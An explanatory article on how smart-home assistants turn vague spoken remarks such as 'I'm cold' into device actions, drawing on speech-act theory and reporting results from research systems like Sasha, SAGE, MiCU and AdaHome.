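# How smart-home assistants interpret vague spoken commands, and where they fail

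## What a vague command leaves unsaid

A smart-home assistant is software that operates household devices, such as lights, heating and locks, in response to spoken requests. Amazon's Alexa is one example, and the open-source platform Home Assistant includes another. These assistants work best when a request names the device and the change, as "turn on the kitchen light" does. But people often say something less exact, such as "it's dark" or "I'm cold", and leave the assistant to work out the rest. A vague command leaves out the device, the room, the operation or the value, or states only a feeling or a goal.

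Even a vague command must lead to a specific outcome, such as the thermostat changing to a particular temperature or staying where it is. Designers disagree about how an assistant should choose that outcome. Some let it act immediately on its best guess, and some have it learn the household's habits. Others make it ask first, limit it to actions whose results the home can check, or require more approval from the user when a mistake could do more harm.

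### From microphone to device

Suppose a person in the living room tells the assistant "I'm cold". A small detector constantly compares incoming sound with a fixed phrase, the wake word. If it misses the phrase, nothing happens. It can also mistake a similar sound from the television for the wake word, and the assistant then treats a conversation between other people as a command.

Speech recognition then turns the recording into text. Missing one consonant can change "turn off the lights" to "turn off the light", so in a home with two lamps, the assistant may turn off only one. If the recording stops at the pause in "turn up the heating ... in the bedroom", the text won't include the room. A plain transcript also omits tone of voice, which may be all that separates a complaint from a joke.

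Interpretation starts from that text. The software has to work out what the speaker is asking for and then ground the request by matching its words to devices and states in the home. Grounding requires the device registry, which lists the home's rooms, devices, permitted operations and value ranges, and the home state, which contains the current readings and settings of everything on that list. The assistant uses both to select a device, an operation and a value. Both can be faulty. The registry may contain a "lamp 2" with no room attached, and the home state may still show yesterday's reading from a sensor with a flat battery.

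In the execution step, the assistant sends the command to the device. A bulb that someone has switched off at the wall will not respond. The assistant then gives a spoken report, such as "Okay, raising the temperature", which may describe the command it sent rather than what the heating did. Mistakes in one step easily carry over to the next. If the transcript wrongly reads "lights", a component that works only from the transcript cannot check the original audio.

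### What the speaker leaves out

A command can be vague because it omits the device or the room. "Turn off the light" is ambiguous if the home has more than one lamp, so vagueness depends on which devices are registered as well as on the wording. "A bit warmer" omits the value. It clearly means turning the thermostat up, but the increase could be half a degree or three degrees. "It's dark" omits the operation. It only describes a condition, so the assistant has to infer that it should switch on a lamp or perhaps open the blinds. "Make it cozy" gives only the goal, and it may require several devices at once.

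*Sasha* (King, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on home control by a large language model (LLM), places such commands on a scale according to how much they leave out. An LLM is a model trained on large amounts of text that can turn a request into a reply or a device command. "Turn on the kitchen light at 8am" is at one end of the scale because it gives the device, action and time. "Lighten up the kitchen in the morning" is moderately under-specified because it only hints at all three, and "Help me wake up" is completely under-specified. For deciding what to do next, the amount missing matters less than which detail is missing, since that determines what the assistant has to find out. The assistant may be able to fill in a missing room just by asking a short question or using the recorded location of the microphone that picked up the command. When the operation is missing, as when someone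 only remarks that it is dark, the assistant needs some knowledge of why people say that.

King and colleagues also distinguish immediate goals from persistent ones. Someone who says "Make it cozy in here" wants a change now, while someone who says "Use natural light when the sun is out" wants a standing automation, a stored rule that a later event triggers without a new command. The wording does not always show which is meant. "I don't want to be cold in the mornings" could be a grumble about today or an instruction for the whole winter. If the assistant wrongly takes it for a complaint about today, the error shows within minutes, but a rule stored by mistake can run for weeks before anyone connects it with the remark.

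### Why "I'm cold" counts as a request

Taken literally, "I'm cold" reports how the speaker feels, without mentioning a device or asking for anything. The philosopher John Searle gave the classic account of how such a sentence can still be a request in *Indirect speech acts* (1979, first published in 1975), which deals with speakers who mean what they say and also mean something more. A person who says "I want you to do it" makes a request by making a statement. The psychologist Herbert Clark's *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (1979) restates the idea with a diner who asks her companion to pass the salt by saying "This soup needs salt". The assertion about the soup logically comes before the request, but Clark adds that the listener need not grasp it first in time.

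Searle linked the common forms of indirect request to the conditions any request must meet. A teaching text from the University of Mosul (2025) lists four: the hearer is able to do the act, the speaker wants the hearer to do it, the speaker attributes a future act to the hearer, and the utterance counts as an attempt to get the hearer to do it. "Can you pass the salt?" asks about the hearer's ability. "I want you to do it" states the speaker's wish. "I'm cold" gives only a reason for wanting some act and leaves the hearer to work out which one.

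*Is Sybil there?* (Ervin-Tripp, 1976), a study of American English directives, argues that people understand most directives without first working out their literal meaning. The exceptions are questions that don't mention what the speaker wants, and some hints. A programmer might be able to list all of a language's set phrases, such as "Can you turn on the light?", but not all the hints people might use, such as "I'm cold."

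The philosopher Paul Grice is the usual source for explaining how a listener gets from a hint to an act. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he proposes that people in a conversation expect one another to contribute what its purpose requires at each stage. He calls this the cooperative principle, and under it he places maxims of quantity (say as much as the exchange needs), quality (say what you have evidence for), relation (be relevant) and manner (be clear). In one of his examples, a driver standing beside a stopped car says "I am out of petrol", and a passer-by answers, "There is a garage round the corner." The answer would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought that the garage might be open and have petrol to sell, so the driver may take that as part of the message. Grice calls something conveyed in this way an implicature. The driver's remark works in much the same way, since it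 states a fact that a helpful stranger takes as a request for help.

"I'm cold" works as a request when the speaker has just used the wake word. She is addressing a machine whose purpose is to operate the house, so the remark would have no point unless she wanted to be warmer. The same words to a friend on the telephone are not a request to change the thermostat. A false wake-up therefore does more damage with hints than with full commands, because an overheard "set the thermostat to 25" at least contains an instruction, while "I'm cold" becomes one only when the assistant mistakenly treats the remark as addressed to it.

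Grice's maxims also suggest that people are sometimes vague because they don't know enough to be specific. In his example, two people are planning a holiday in France. One asks where a friend lives, and the other replies "Somewhere in the South of France". The reply is less informative than the question requires because the speaker doesn't know anything more precise. A person who feels a chill may likewise not know whether the fan, an open window or the heating is to blame, so if she named the thermostat she would be guessing at the cause.

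According to Grice, a hearer works out an implicature from the conventional meaning of the words, the cooperative principle, the context, background knowledge, and the fact that both parties share all this and know or assume that they do. An assistant has the words and, through its sensors, some of the context. But the speaker may be wrong about what information they share. She may suppose that the assistant has a reading from a window that has no sensor, or be unaware of a reading that it does have. Even a hearer with all the relevant information may not reach one answer, because, as Grice observes, several different suppositions can each make sense of what the speaker said, and the list of them may be open. The theory explains why "I'm cold" is a request, but not what the request is for. What the speaker conveys is then a disjunction: turn up the heating, or stop the fan, or see to the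 window, and so on.

Clark holds that a reply must deal at least with the last meaning in the chain, the one the speaker was driving at. "Yes, I can" is a poor answer to "Can you tell me what time it is?" An assistant that responds to "I'm cold" with sympathy, or with the current temperature, fails in the same way. A reply can also be an action. A person whom a friend asks for a dollar can reach for a wallet, and an assistant can turn on the heating. Clark also counts a question such as "Which museum?" as cooperative when the hearer cannot tell which museum the speaker means, even though the speaker did not expect the question. Grice extends the maxims to physical help. A person who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. "A bit warmer" also calls for the right amount, but the speaker has not worked out how many degrees that is.

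Computer scientists took up the question early. In *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts*, Allen and Perrault treat the actions people perform by speaking as a concern for anyone designing a system to cooperate with a user on a task.

### The task stated formally

Let *u* be the text of the request, *R* the device registry and *S* the home state. An action is a triple *a* = (*d*, *o*, *v*) of a device, an operation and a value, where the value stays blank for operations such as "off". The action is valid if *R* contains *d*, if *d* supports *o*, and if *v* lies in the permitted range. The assistant computes

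*f*(*u*, *R*, *S*) = [*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ], or *q*, or refusal.

The list holds one or more valid actions. The symbol *q* stands for a clarification question, which the assistant asks when it does not know which action the user wants. In a refusal, the assistant declines to act because the request is impossible, forbidden or too uncertain. Unlike a clarification question, a confirmation comes after the assistant has selected its list, which it holds back until the user approves. For a standing automation, the output is a trigger, such as a sensor value, and the list of actions to run when it occurs.

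Let *I*(*u*, *R*, *S*) be the set of responses that a reasonable speaker of *u* could want in this home at this moment. A fully specified command leaves one response in the set, but a vague command usually leaves several, and the assistant has to choose among them or ask. Validity does not help it choose, because validity depends on *R* and not on what the speaker meant. A validity check will reject a command to a lamp that does not exist, but it will pass a command to the balcony lamp when the speaker meant the one over the sofa.

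The first prototype that King and colleagues built, before their fuller system Sasha, fits this scheme closely. Its prompt contains instructions, the user's command and a description of the home's rooms, devices and settings in JSON, a structured text format. The model returns either new device settings or the status "failure". The prompt includes no option for returning a question, so the model has to either guess what an unclear request means or reject it.

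A small home makes the size of the problem visible.

| Device | Place | Permitted operations | State now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-room light | Living room | On, off, brightness 1–100% | On, 40% |
| Balcony light | Balcony | On, off | On |
| Thermostat | Living room | Target 15–28 °C | 21 °C |
| Fan | Living room | Off, speeds 1–3 | Speed 2 |
| Window sensor | Living room | Reading only | Window open |
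| Lock | Front door | Lock, unlock | Locked |

"Turn off the light" has two possible interpretations here, or three if the speaker would be happy with both lights off, and "I'm cold" has many more.

| What the speaker may want | What the assistant could do |
|---|---|
| A warmer room | Raise the thermostat to 22 °C, 23 °C or higher |
| No moving air | Turn the fan off |
| Less moving air | Set the fan to speed 1 |
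| Quick relief and a warmer room | Turn the fan off and raise the thermostat |
| The window shut | Mention that it is open, since no device can close it |
| Heat, but none wasted | Mention the window and hold the heating until someone shuts it |
| A lasting change | Store a rule, such as 22 °C every evening or fan off when the window opens |
| Nothing from the house | Take no action, because the remark was for somebody else |

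In whole degrees, the thermostat can stay at 21 °C or go to any of seven higher targets, and the fan can stay at speed 2, drop to speed 1 or stop. That makes 24 combinations, 23 of which would make the speaker feel warmer. Few people would want 28 °C, but the registry permits it. The home state rules out many of the options. If the fan is off and the window is closed, most of the second table no longer applies, and the thermostat is nearly the only candidate left. No sensible reading involves the lights. The lock is relevant only if the speaker is standing outside the front door and wants to come in, and a wrong guess about that could let in a stranger.

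### How assistants coped before language models

Older assistants reduced the problem by limiting in advance what a person could ask for. A common design sorted each sentence into one of a fixed set of purposes, called intents, and filled in blanks, called slots. "Set the living-room thermostat to 22" would yield the intent *set temperature*, with "living room" in the room slot and 22 in the value slot. Developers trained a classifier on example sentences to pick the intent and a second component to find the words for the slots. The trained classifier could handle some rewording but could not add an intent that nobody had defined. "I'm cold" fills no slots, so the assistant needed a stored default for each missing item. Without suitable training examples, the classifier would pick the highest-scoring intent, or the assistant would apologize if the score fell below a threshold. "Make it cozy"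 is hard to handle this way even with more examples, because the right actions differ from one home to the next.

Sentence templates are stricter still. Home Assistant's conversation engine matches strings, and users can add patterns to it. In a thread on the platform's forum, *Voice PE to control Ecobee*, a user describes writing patterns so that a mother-in-law who is losing her sight could adjust an Ecobee thermostat by saying how she felt. The user defined an intent with templates such as "I'm {temperature_direction}" and "It's too {temperature_direction}", and six words that could fill the slot: freezing, cold, cool, warm, hot and boiling. A script then raised the target temperature by two degrees for "freezing" or "cold" and by one for "cool", and lowered it by one for "warm" and by two for "hot" or "boiling".

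The script's author did the interpreting in advance, deciding that feeling cold concerns the thermostat, that the target should go up, and by how much. In the example home, the script would turn up the heating even with a fan running and a window open. "I'm warm" would lower the heating even if the speaker was content. "I'm a bit chilly" and "my feet are like ice" match no template. The script includes a spoken fallback for words it doesn't recognise, but the fallback would never run because the script already handles all six words the slot accepts. The assistant failed to recognise even the listed phrases, and nobody in the thread established why. One thread can't show how often templates fail, but it does show how much work a relative who is willing to edit configuration files may have to do to cover a single feeling.

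Routines leave the whole decision to the user. King and colleagues give the example of a person who wants "it's party time" to set the lights and the stereo. That person must first hard-code the response in a tool such as If This Then That (IFTTT), a service that links triggers to actions. They cite a count of around 3,000 smart-home routines on IFTTT, with nearly two million installations, and conclude that users have many goals which assistants do not meet unaided. The figure is good evidence of demand but weaker evidence that assistants misunderstood anyone, since a person may also install a routine to avoid speaking at all. A spoken routine also responds only to wording the user has set up, so "some friends are coming over" will not run the party routine unless the user added that phrase too.

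Before LLMs arrived, researchers tried to make assistants understand less direct commands. King and colleagues describe a grammar called VISH, whose designers used it to train models on goal-like remarks, so that "the blinds are too low" would raise the blinds. That remark still names the device and implies which way to move it. The system did not support "make it cozy in here," which names no device and implies no direction.

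In June 2024 Home Assistant let LLMs from OpenAI and Google control devices, so users no longer had to worry about wording a command exactly. According to Home Assistant's *AI agents for the smart home* (2024), the developers built the models' access on the existing intents, the platform's smallest interface, which supports operating devices and querying information but not administrative work. Users choose which devices to expose. The model can therefore interpret "my feet are like ice" without a template, but it can act on it only through intents that people have already defined.

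## Acting at once on the model's best guess

The most direct way to handle "I'm cold" is to have a language model pick the most likely action and send it to the device immediately. If the speaker dislikes the result, she can say so and the assistant can try again. There is a good argument for this view, which is the closest of the five to what Google and Amazon advertise.

People speak in terms of goals, such as being warmer, but an assistant that needs a device name makes them translate the goal into a command for a particular device. King and colleagues cite earlier research in which users expected such systems to understand basic goals. LLMs can do much of this translation because their training text is full of everyday situations, so developers don't have to write a rule that connects, for example, tiredness with coffee. Even an older language model, trained only on fiction, could recognise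 daily activities from the objects people use in them.

Questions also have a cost. Suppose the best guess is right with probability *p*, a wrong action costs the user *e* in annoyance, and a question costs her *k*. Guessing then costs (1 − *p*)*e* on average. Asking costs *k* every time, even if the answer always leads to the right action. Guessing is the better policy as long as

(1 − *p*)*e* < *k*.

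If the assistant guesses right 19 times in 20, asking first is worthwhile only when a mistake is more than 20 times as annoying as a question. Correcting a lamp that comes on by mistake takes one more sentence, which is about as much effort as answering a question would have been. Acting at once makes sense if guesses are usually right and mistakes cause little trouble.

### A home written out as text

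In *Get ready for a party*, King, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in its simplest form with OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Their prompt told the model that it was an AI controlling a smart home and listed every device and its current state in JSON, along with the room the user was in. It then gave the command, instructed the model to change the device state as appropriate, and requested an answer in JSON. The researchers gave the model no sample answers, no special training and no way to decline. The later prototype that led to Sasha added the option of answering "failure".

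The team connected the model to a real living room with three color lights and a stereo on a smart plug. When told to set up for a party, the model turned on the stereo and made the lights loop through colors. The prompt showed only that the lights had an "effect" setting with the value "none", so the model probably got the name of the color loop from its training text. When the command was "I'm cold", it set the lights to warm white and turned on the stereo. No device on the list could heat the room, but the prompt still required a change.

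The odd response makes more sense given that the model could not see the room and knew each device only by its name and some settings. In the *Sasha* paper, King and colleagues attribute the plan to links between the words of the command and the names of rooms, devices and settings. The name "lamp" suggests reading and soft light as well as something that switches on. A smart plug suggests almost nothing, since anything could be plugged into it, but the name "humidifier_plug" or "guitar_amp_plug" indicates its use. The names therefore affect what the assistant does, although the owner may have typed them in a hurry during setup. If she later plugs a heater into "humidifier_plug" without renaming it, the model has no reason to choose that plug when she says she is cold.

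### How people rated the plans

King and colleagues wrote 40 vague commands to find out whether people would want such plans. Half called for an immediate change and half for a standing automation. GPT-4 produced a plan for each command in three imaginary homes. One had only lights, another added climate control and entertainment, and the third also had security devices, a robot vacuum and other appliances. Twenty annotators of varied ages each rated 30 plans, with five annotators per plan, and explained what they liked or disliked. Of the 600 ratings, 275 were "very satisfied".

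Some plans were impressive. In the home with only lights, the model responded to "help me lower my power bill" with a rule to turn off the lights in any room after 15 minutes without motion. For "help me wind down", it dimmed and warmed the lights in two rooms, turned off the rest, set the thermostat to 68 °F, lowered the speaker's volume and switched off the television. One annotator wrote that the AI had a better idea of winding down than she did.

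Annotators consistently rated about 47% of the plans highly, disagreed on another 40%, and consistently disliked the remaining 13%. In the home with only lights, for example, the model responded to "Let the guest in" by turning on the entry light. One annotator thought this was the most useful thing the home could do, while another wanted the assistant to say that it could not open the door.

Three researchers then coded the 325 less than fully satisfied responses and identified seven types of failure.

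| Failure | Command | What the plan did | The problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant device, no better one available | "Stop cleaning after sunset" | Told the smart speaker to stop cleaning at sunset | The home had nothing that cleans |
| Suitable device left out | "Make it less stuffy in here" | Set the thermostat to 70 °F | An annotator would also have used the diffuser |
| Extra device | "Give me some privacy" | Turned off all lights and audio devices | An annotator wanted the lights left on |
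| Invented device | "Don't clean when people are here" | Turned off a cleaning robot when someone moved in the entry | The home had no robot |
| Doubtful setting | "Make it cozy in here" | Lowered the speaker's volume, among other changes | The volume might already have been low |
| Poorly chosen sensor | "Don't clean when people are here" | Used motion in the entry to tell whether anyone was home | People can be at home without being in the entry |
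| Unclear trigger value | "Turn the heat off when it's hot outside" | Turned the heating off in "hot" weather | The plan gave no temperature |

People judged plans most harshly when they used an irrelevant device in a home that had no suitable one, followed by plans that used an invented device. Both failures became rarer as the home gained devices, because the model then had something suitable to choose. But the model also had more devices to overlook, and when a home could meet the goal, the most common failure was using an extra device.

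King and colleagues also compared models automatically. They counted a false positive when a plan operated a device in a home that had none relevant to the command, and a false negative when the model declined although a relevant device existed. False positives made up 16% of GPT-4's responses and 32% of GPT-3.5's. For Llama 2, an open model from Meta, the figure was 28 or 29%, and between 19 and 38% of its responses contained no usable JSON. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the rates describe the approach's early results. The count also relied on broad categories of device, taken from popular IFTTT routines, so a plan could pass by adjusting the thermostat when the speaker wanted the fan off.

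### Checking for a suitable device first

Sasha tries to avoid false positives by splitting the work into five stages. In the first (clarifying), the model only decides whether any device in the home is relevant. If so, it selects the smallest relevant set of devices (filtering), then chooses their settings, or a trigger and settings for a standing automation (planning). Ordinary software then sends the commands. Finally, the assistant describes what it did, and the user can ask for changes.

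The command "I'm tired" shows how the first stage works. In the home with only lights, Sasha will probably find nothing relevant and ask for more information. If the speaker adds that she needs help waking up, the model can connect waking with bright light and continue. If she says instead that she could use some coffee, Sasha declines because there is no coffee maker. Without the check, the model would have turned on a light to provide "a bright, energizing atmosphere to help you get ready for your coffee".

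With all three reasoning stages, GPT-4's false-positive rate fell by 15 percentage points from 16%, and GPT-3.5's fell by 16 points from 32%. Giving the relevance check its own step mattered most for GPT-3.5, whose rate fell by no more than two points when the same prompt also asked it to select the devices. The researchers did not run Llama 2 through the stages.

Sasha became much better at declining requests it could not fulfil, but false negatives rose by four points for GPT-4 and three for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's mean response time also rose, from 9.5 to 14.8 seconds. Sasha hardly improved at choosing among devices that might suit a request. The relevance score, which reflects the share of relevant devices in its plans, rose by 0.01 for GPT-4 and 0.02 for GPT-3.5 on a scale from −1 to 1.

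The relevance check also cannot detect that a remark has two meanings. In the home with a coffee pot, "I'm tired" passes immediately because coffee is relevant to tiredness. The speaker may want to go to bed instead, but Sasha asks for more information only when it finds too little to work with.

### Seven people in a test home

For a more realistic trial, King and colleagues furnished a large lab with lights, curtains, a coffee pot, a kettle, a fan, a music player, a television and a pretend cleaning robot that lit up instead of cleaning. Seven people acted out coming home, getting up and hosting a party, and then scenes from their own routines. They could phrase commands as they liked, and a researcher typed them in.

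Participants gave Sasha 198 commands and needed an average of about three to reach a goal. They used feedback to adjust a plan at a rate of 0.27, and Sasha rejected 6% of commands. When one man said he was too hot after his shower and wanted some cleaning done, Sasha started the fan and the cleaning robot. When he said his parents were coming, it set warm lights, played jazz, made coffee, opened the curtains, started the robot and turned off the television. He said he felt as though it had thought of everything.

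Most corrections were simple. When one woman said she was going to relax, the assistant turned off the television, and she got it back on with one more sentence. But another participant asked for a cooler tone in her reading lamp and got deep blue. When she said that was too cool, the lamp turned deep red, and her next correction turned it pinkish. The argument for guessing depends on mistakes taking about one extra sentence to fix, but after three requests she still didn't have the light she wanted.

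Another participant told Sasha that a friend had thrown up in the kitchen. Sasha turned the light to full brightness and sent the cleaning robot. The participant at first liked that Sasha had connected the mess with the robot, but then pointed out that this kind of robot can't clean up vomit and would spread it around. The robot's name indicated its purpose but not its limits.

The trial suggests that people can speak freely to Sasha, but its conditions favored the system. Participants had seen a demonstration, the researchers asked them to overlook the delays, and nobody had to live with the results. The study also left out standing automations.

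Sasha had another weakness that might not show up in a single session. Its description of the home listed each device's settings but not their current values. A user who says "Light it up a bit" wants more light than there is now, but without the current brightness, the model could only choose a level that sounded plausible. With the randomness in its output turned off, it would choose the same level every time.

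### Looking things up before acting

*SAGE* (Rivkin, Hogan and colleagues, 2023) lets the model look up missing information while it handles a request. The model can call a set of tools, which are small programs, in any order. One reads a device's current state, another fetches the technical instructions for operating it, and others search the user's past requests, the calendar or the television schedule. The model receives each result before choosing the next step. If a device rejects a badly formed command, the model also receives the error message and can often correct the command.

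In one demonstration, the model carries out a sequence of steps that nobody programmed in advance. The user says, "Put on the game by the dresser." The model searches for the user's sports preferences, finds none and asks the user. It then looks up the channel and works out which television stands by the dresser. The home stores a photograph of each device in its surroundings, and a second model picks the photograph that best matches the user's description, so a visitor can refer to a television without knowing its registered name. Finally, the first model turns the set on and changes the channel.

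The question about sports was a compromise over how often to question the user. Rivkin and colleagues found that a model with a tool for asking questions could become too cautious and ask about things it could have looked up. They therefore wrote prompts that discourage it from asking too often, and they call the right balance an open research problem.

The SAGE researchers disabled its question tool for the tests, so the results show how well the system guesses after looking things up. The 50 tasks took place in a simulated home modeled on a real one with two televisions, a refrigerator, a dishwasher and four lights. With GPT-4, SAGE completed about 75% of them, compared with 30% for earlier LLM methods. Those methods had no access to photographs or user preferences, and one was a version of Sasha without its clarifying and feedback stages. Much of the gap therefore comes from SAGE's access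 to more information.

A manual analysis of the remaining errors covered nine tasks that GPT-4 failed in all three runs. In three, the model addressed the wrong part of a device, such as the freezer compartment of a refrigerator. In the other six, it misunderstood a somewhat vague command. An assistant can look up a fan's speed but not whether the fan bothers the person who says "I'm cold".

### A small model trained for one platform

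The systems described so far used general models and put everything about the home into the prompt. *MiCU* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small model specifically to interpret smart-home commands. MiCU now does this in Xiaomi Home, a Chinese platform with 114.6 million monthly users. In a typical request, a user asks for the bedroom desk lamp's "Bright" mode, but the lamp has no such mode, so the right action is to raise its brightness.

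Usage logs record what people said but not reliably what they wanted, so the team had to construct the correct answers. It generated 30,000 easy examples by filling sentence templates from device specifications, so their answers were known from the start. It took 20,000 hard examples from real user commands. People first labeled nearly 1,000 of these and wrote out their reasoning. The large model DeepSeek-R1 then labeled the rest, using similar solved cases as a guide, a review of its own answers and a vote among several attempts. People checked and corrected the labels.

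The model trains first on general Chinese text and long documents, then on easy examples, and then on hard ones. Next, it learns to copy reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote after being shown the correct action. In a final round of reinforcement learning, it produces several answers to each command and is rewarded for those with the right format, device, operation and value. On 9,000 hand-labeled samples from user logs, the full system reached 94.61% accuracy, up from 93.68% before the last two steps. Reversing the easy and hard stages lowered accuracy to 66.37%.

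The best general model in the comparison, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 74.60%, and the platform's older rules scored 66.32%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 73.10% with 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while MiCU has four billion. The general models had worked examples and detailed guidelines in their prompts but no training on Xiaomi's data. MiCU probably learned some of the platform's own conventions, such as which of several matching devices takes priority, which helps on Xiaomi Home but isn't the same as understanding people better. Device priority was also the most common source of error in a sample of 100 failures involving lights.

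A trained model can also work with much less description in the prompt. Device specifications, such as the permitted brightness range, made up 94% of the context on average. A faster version, MiCU-fast, replaces the specification for each category of device with a single special token (tokens are the units of text a model reads). The model learns to convert each token into its specification and back, then to answer questions about the specification's details. This shortened prompts by 31.9% but lowered accuracy to 94.01%. In deployment, the service answered in 173 milliseconds on average, while the GPT-4 version of Sasha took almost 15 seconds.

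During a one-week trial, Han and colleagues sent half of the app's commands to MiCU and the other half to the old rules, and measured how often users manually corrected the action. The correction rate fell from 4.16% to 2.59%. The paper's headline reduction of 1.57% is the difference in percentage points. The relative reduction is about 38%, although the paper gives 37.37%.

Expert annotators also checked 570 complex sessions from each group and judged 78.3% of MiCU's actions correct, compared with 47.1% under the old rules. This is a gain of 31.2 percentage points, or 66% in relative terms. The paper's abstract gives 32.05%, which matches neither figure.

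If users corrected every mistake and nothing else, MiCU was wrong 2.59% of the time. At that rate, asking first is better than guessing only if a mistake is more than about 39 times as bad for the user as a question. But the rate includes commands that need no guessing, such as "turn on the kitchen light". In the complex sessions MiCU was wrong 21.7% of the time, so a mistake would need to be only about five times as bad as a question. The 2.59% figure may also be too low, because someone who uses the wall switch instead of correcting the app may never be counted.

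### What Google and Amazon promise

Amazon (2023) argued for acting on the obvious guess when it introduced a new language model for Alexa. It said that anyone who heard a person say she was cold would know to turn up the heat, and that Alexa could now do the same. Amazon's help page for the current version, *Controlling Your Smart Home with Alexa+*, gives a similar example, in which a user says "It's dark in this room" and Alexa adjusts the lighting in the appropriate room.

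Gemini for Home is Google's replacement for its older home assistant. The launch announcement, also titled *Gemini for Home*, describes a user upstairs who says she is about to cook and asks for the lights by the stove. The assistant turns on the kitchen lights downstairs. An older assistant might have used the microphone's location and turned on lights on the wrong floor. Gemini for Home can also follow exceptions, such as a request to turn off all the lights except those in the office.

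*100 new ways to make your day easier with Gemini for Home*, by Google product manager Alexander (2026), has a longer list of sample commands. A user can say that it's a little chilly and ask the assistant to heat things up, or set the thermostat to 72 degrees and then say "Make it a little warmer". She can also ask for lights the color of the ocean, or change her mind mid-sentence and have the lights dimmed instead of turned off.

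Most of these examples leave out only one thing. "Heat things up" makes clear which way the temperature should go, and "a little warmer" follows a command that named the thermostat. The ocean has several colors, but few people would mind getting the wrong blue. "I'm cold" is harder to interpret. Amazon's answer suits a closed room with the heating turned low, but not the example home with its open window.

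The assistant Google describes also sometimes asks questions instead of guessing. When a user asks it to add the ingredients for Pad Thai to her shopping list, it may first ask about portions or dietary restrictions.

Google's two consumer pages give no figures on how often the assistant infers the right action. Google's *Gemini for Home* post for developers says that a smart home is only as good as its device integrations, the software links through which devices report their states and accept commands. Consumer Reports, an independent reviewer, found Alexa+ a big step forward for controlling a home, with an occasional odd glitch.

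### Whether a plausible plan is the wanted one

Much of the evidence for guessing comes from people other than the speaker judging whether a plan makes sense. In *Get ready for a party*, King and colleagues told their three raters to call a response good if they could imagine someone being satisfied with it. Sasha's annotators imagined that they had given the command themselves. The experts who checked MiCU's complex sessions inferred the users' intentions from the records. All of them could recognise a foolish plan, but they would also accept a sensible plan that the speaker did not want.

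Even by the 2023 study's lenient standard, guessing failed when the remark had no obvious purpose. Three simulated homes received the same three commands, ten times each. "Turn on the light" scored a perfect 1.00 in every home. "Get ready for a party" scored about 0.65 in the two homes that had only lights, where the model lit every room including the bedroom, and 1.00 in the home that also had televisions and a speaker. "I am tired" scored 0.00, 0.17 and 0.00, with no improvement from the extra devices, because the model almost always turned on all the lights.

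When the researchers extended the command to "I am tired and I need to work", the model turned on the living-room lights and left everything else off. With "I am tired and I want to sleep", it turned on only the bedside lamp and sometimes lowered the volume of the television and speaker. Both versions scored 1.00. The model could already connect tiredness with work or sleep, and lacked only the speaker's reason for mentioning it. King and colleagues suggest that it should have asked for clarification or done nothing in response to the original command, and that it made something up because LLMs cannot recognize when they lack information. They may be right, but the prompt told the model to change the devices and offered no other response, so its bad guess doesn't show whether it could recognize that it was guessing.

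These were early models, and a better one may guess right more often when the prompt includes the time of day, since most people who say they are tired at eleven at night want to sleep. But it still has to give the same answer to two people who say the same thing in the same circumstances, unless it has information about them. In Sasha's test home, two participants acted out leaving the house. One wanted everything turned off, and when the cleaning robot stayed on, she worried that something might go wrong while she was out. For the other, Sasha turned off the lights, television and music and started the robot, and he said that was exactly what he would expect.

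## Learning what a household means by its words

The two participants' wishes about the cleaning robot in Sasha's test home were both reasonable, and the assistant could not have worked out from general knowledge which person wanted what. "Cozy" and "warm" raise the same problem. One household may mean the heater by "cozy", and another may mean the heater with the lights off. A model's training text covers the range of things people mean by such words, but which meaning applies in a particular home depends on the people who live there. On the second view, the assistant has to learn it from them.

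An assistant that learns from a household takes an additional input, *C*, the record of the household's earlier commands and the actions that followed them. In the notation used earlier, it computes *f*(*u*, *R*, *S*, *C*) instead of *f*(*u*, *R*, *S*), so the same words can produce different results in two homes with the same devices in the same state.

Learning also affects when an assistant should ask rather than guess. If a household says "make it cozy" on *n* evenings, guessing causes an average total inconvenience of *n*(1 − *p*)*e*, and asking every time causes *nk*. Asking once and remembering the answer reduces the total to *k*, but only if the answer stays the same from one evening to the next and the assistant records it correctly.

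### A house that learned from its light switches

The idea predates today's spoken assistants. *The Neural Network House* (Mozer, 1998) describes ACHE (adaptive control of home environments), a system for controlling lighting, heating, ventilation and hot water in a converted schoolhouse near Boulder, Colorado. ACHE took no spoken commands. Residents used the switches and thermostats as usual, and the system treated each manual adjustment as a sign that it had failed to meet a need.

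ACHE also had to save energy, which it could not do by simply copying the residents' settings. Mozer therefore put both aims in dollars. If *d*(*x*ₜ) is the cost of discomfort in the state of the house at time *t*, and *e*(*u*ₜ) is the cost of the energy that ACHE's decision uses, the best policy is the one with the lowest long-run average of

*d*(*x*ₜ) + *e*(*u*ₜ).

This requires putting a price on the residents' discomfort. Mozer explored two ways to set that price. The first was to estimate the productivity lost when ACHE didn't do what the residents wanted, and the second was to adjust the price over several months based on how much they were willing to pay for gas and electricity.

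ACHE's lighting controller started from the assumption that residents had no preference, so it left the light off the first time someone entered a room. If the person switched the light on, ACHE learned that the discomfort of darkness outweighed the price of electricity. On the next visit it chose the lowest brightness, and if the person turned that up, it tried a higher level the time after. Within three or four visits, it found the dimmest light the resident would accept.

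ACHE also tested the residents by occasionally choosing a dimmer setting than the one it rated best. If nobody complained, it lowered its estimate of that setting's cost, and eventually rated it best. This is a sensible way to save electricity when the switch is within reach. But a person with her hands full may put up with a dim room, and ACHE would treat the lack of complaint as evidence that the dimmer light was acceptable.

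### Remembering the plans people approve

A spoken command gives an assistant a label for the occasion, which ACHE lacked. The assistant can store one set of preferences under "cozy" and another under "study". *AdaHome* (Lim, Li and Stein, 2026) builds this kind of memory around a small language model that runs on a cheap computer in the home.

AdaHome first sorts each command into one of three categories. A direct command, such as "Turn on bedroom light", names the device and action. An indirect command, such as "The room is too hot", leaves them out, but the current state of the devices should make them clear. An ambiguous command, such as "I want to relax", depends on the user's preferences. The model turns direct commands straight into actions. For the other two categories, it first writes a draft of at most eight words about what the user wants. Ordinary software then checks that the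 devices exist and support the chosen settings.

If the command is ambiguous, AdaHome shows the user the plan before carrying it out, and the user approves or corrects it. The model then reduces the command to one or two words, so that "movie night" and "let's watch a movie" get the same label. A second model converts those words into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar meanings. AdaHome stores the embedding with the time and the final state of each device.

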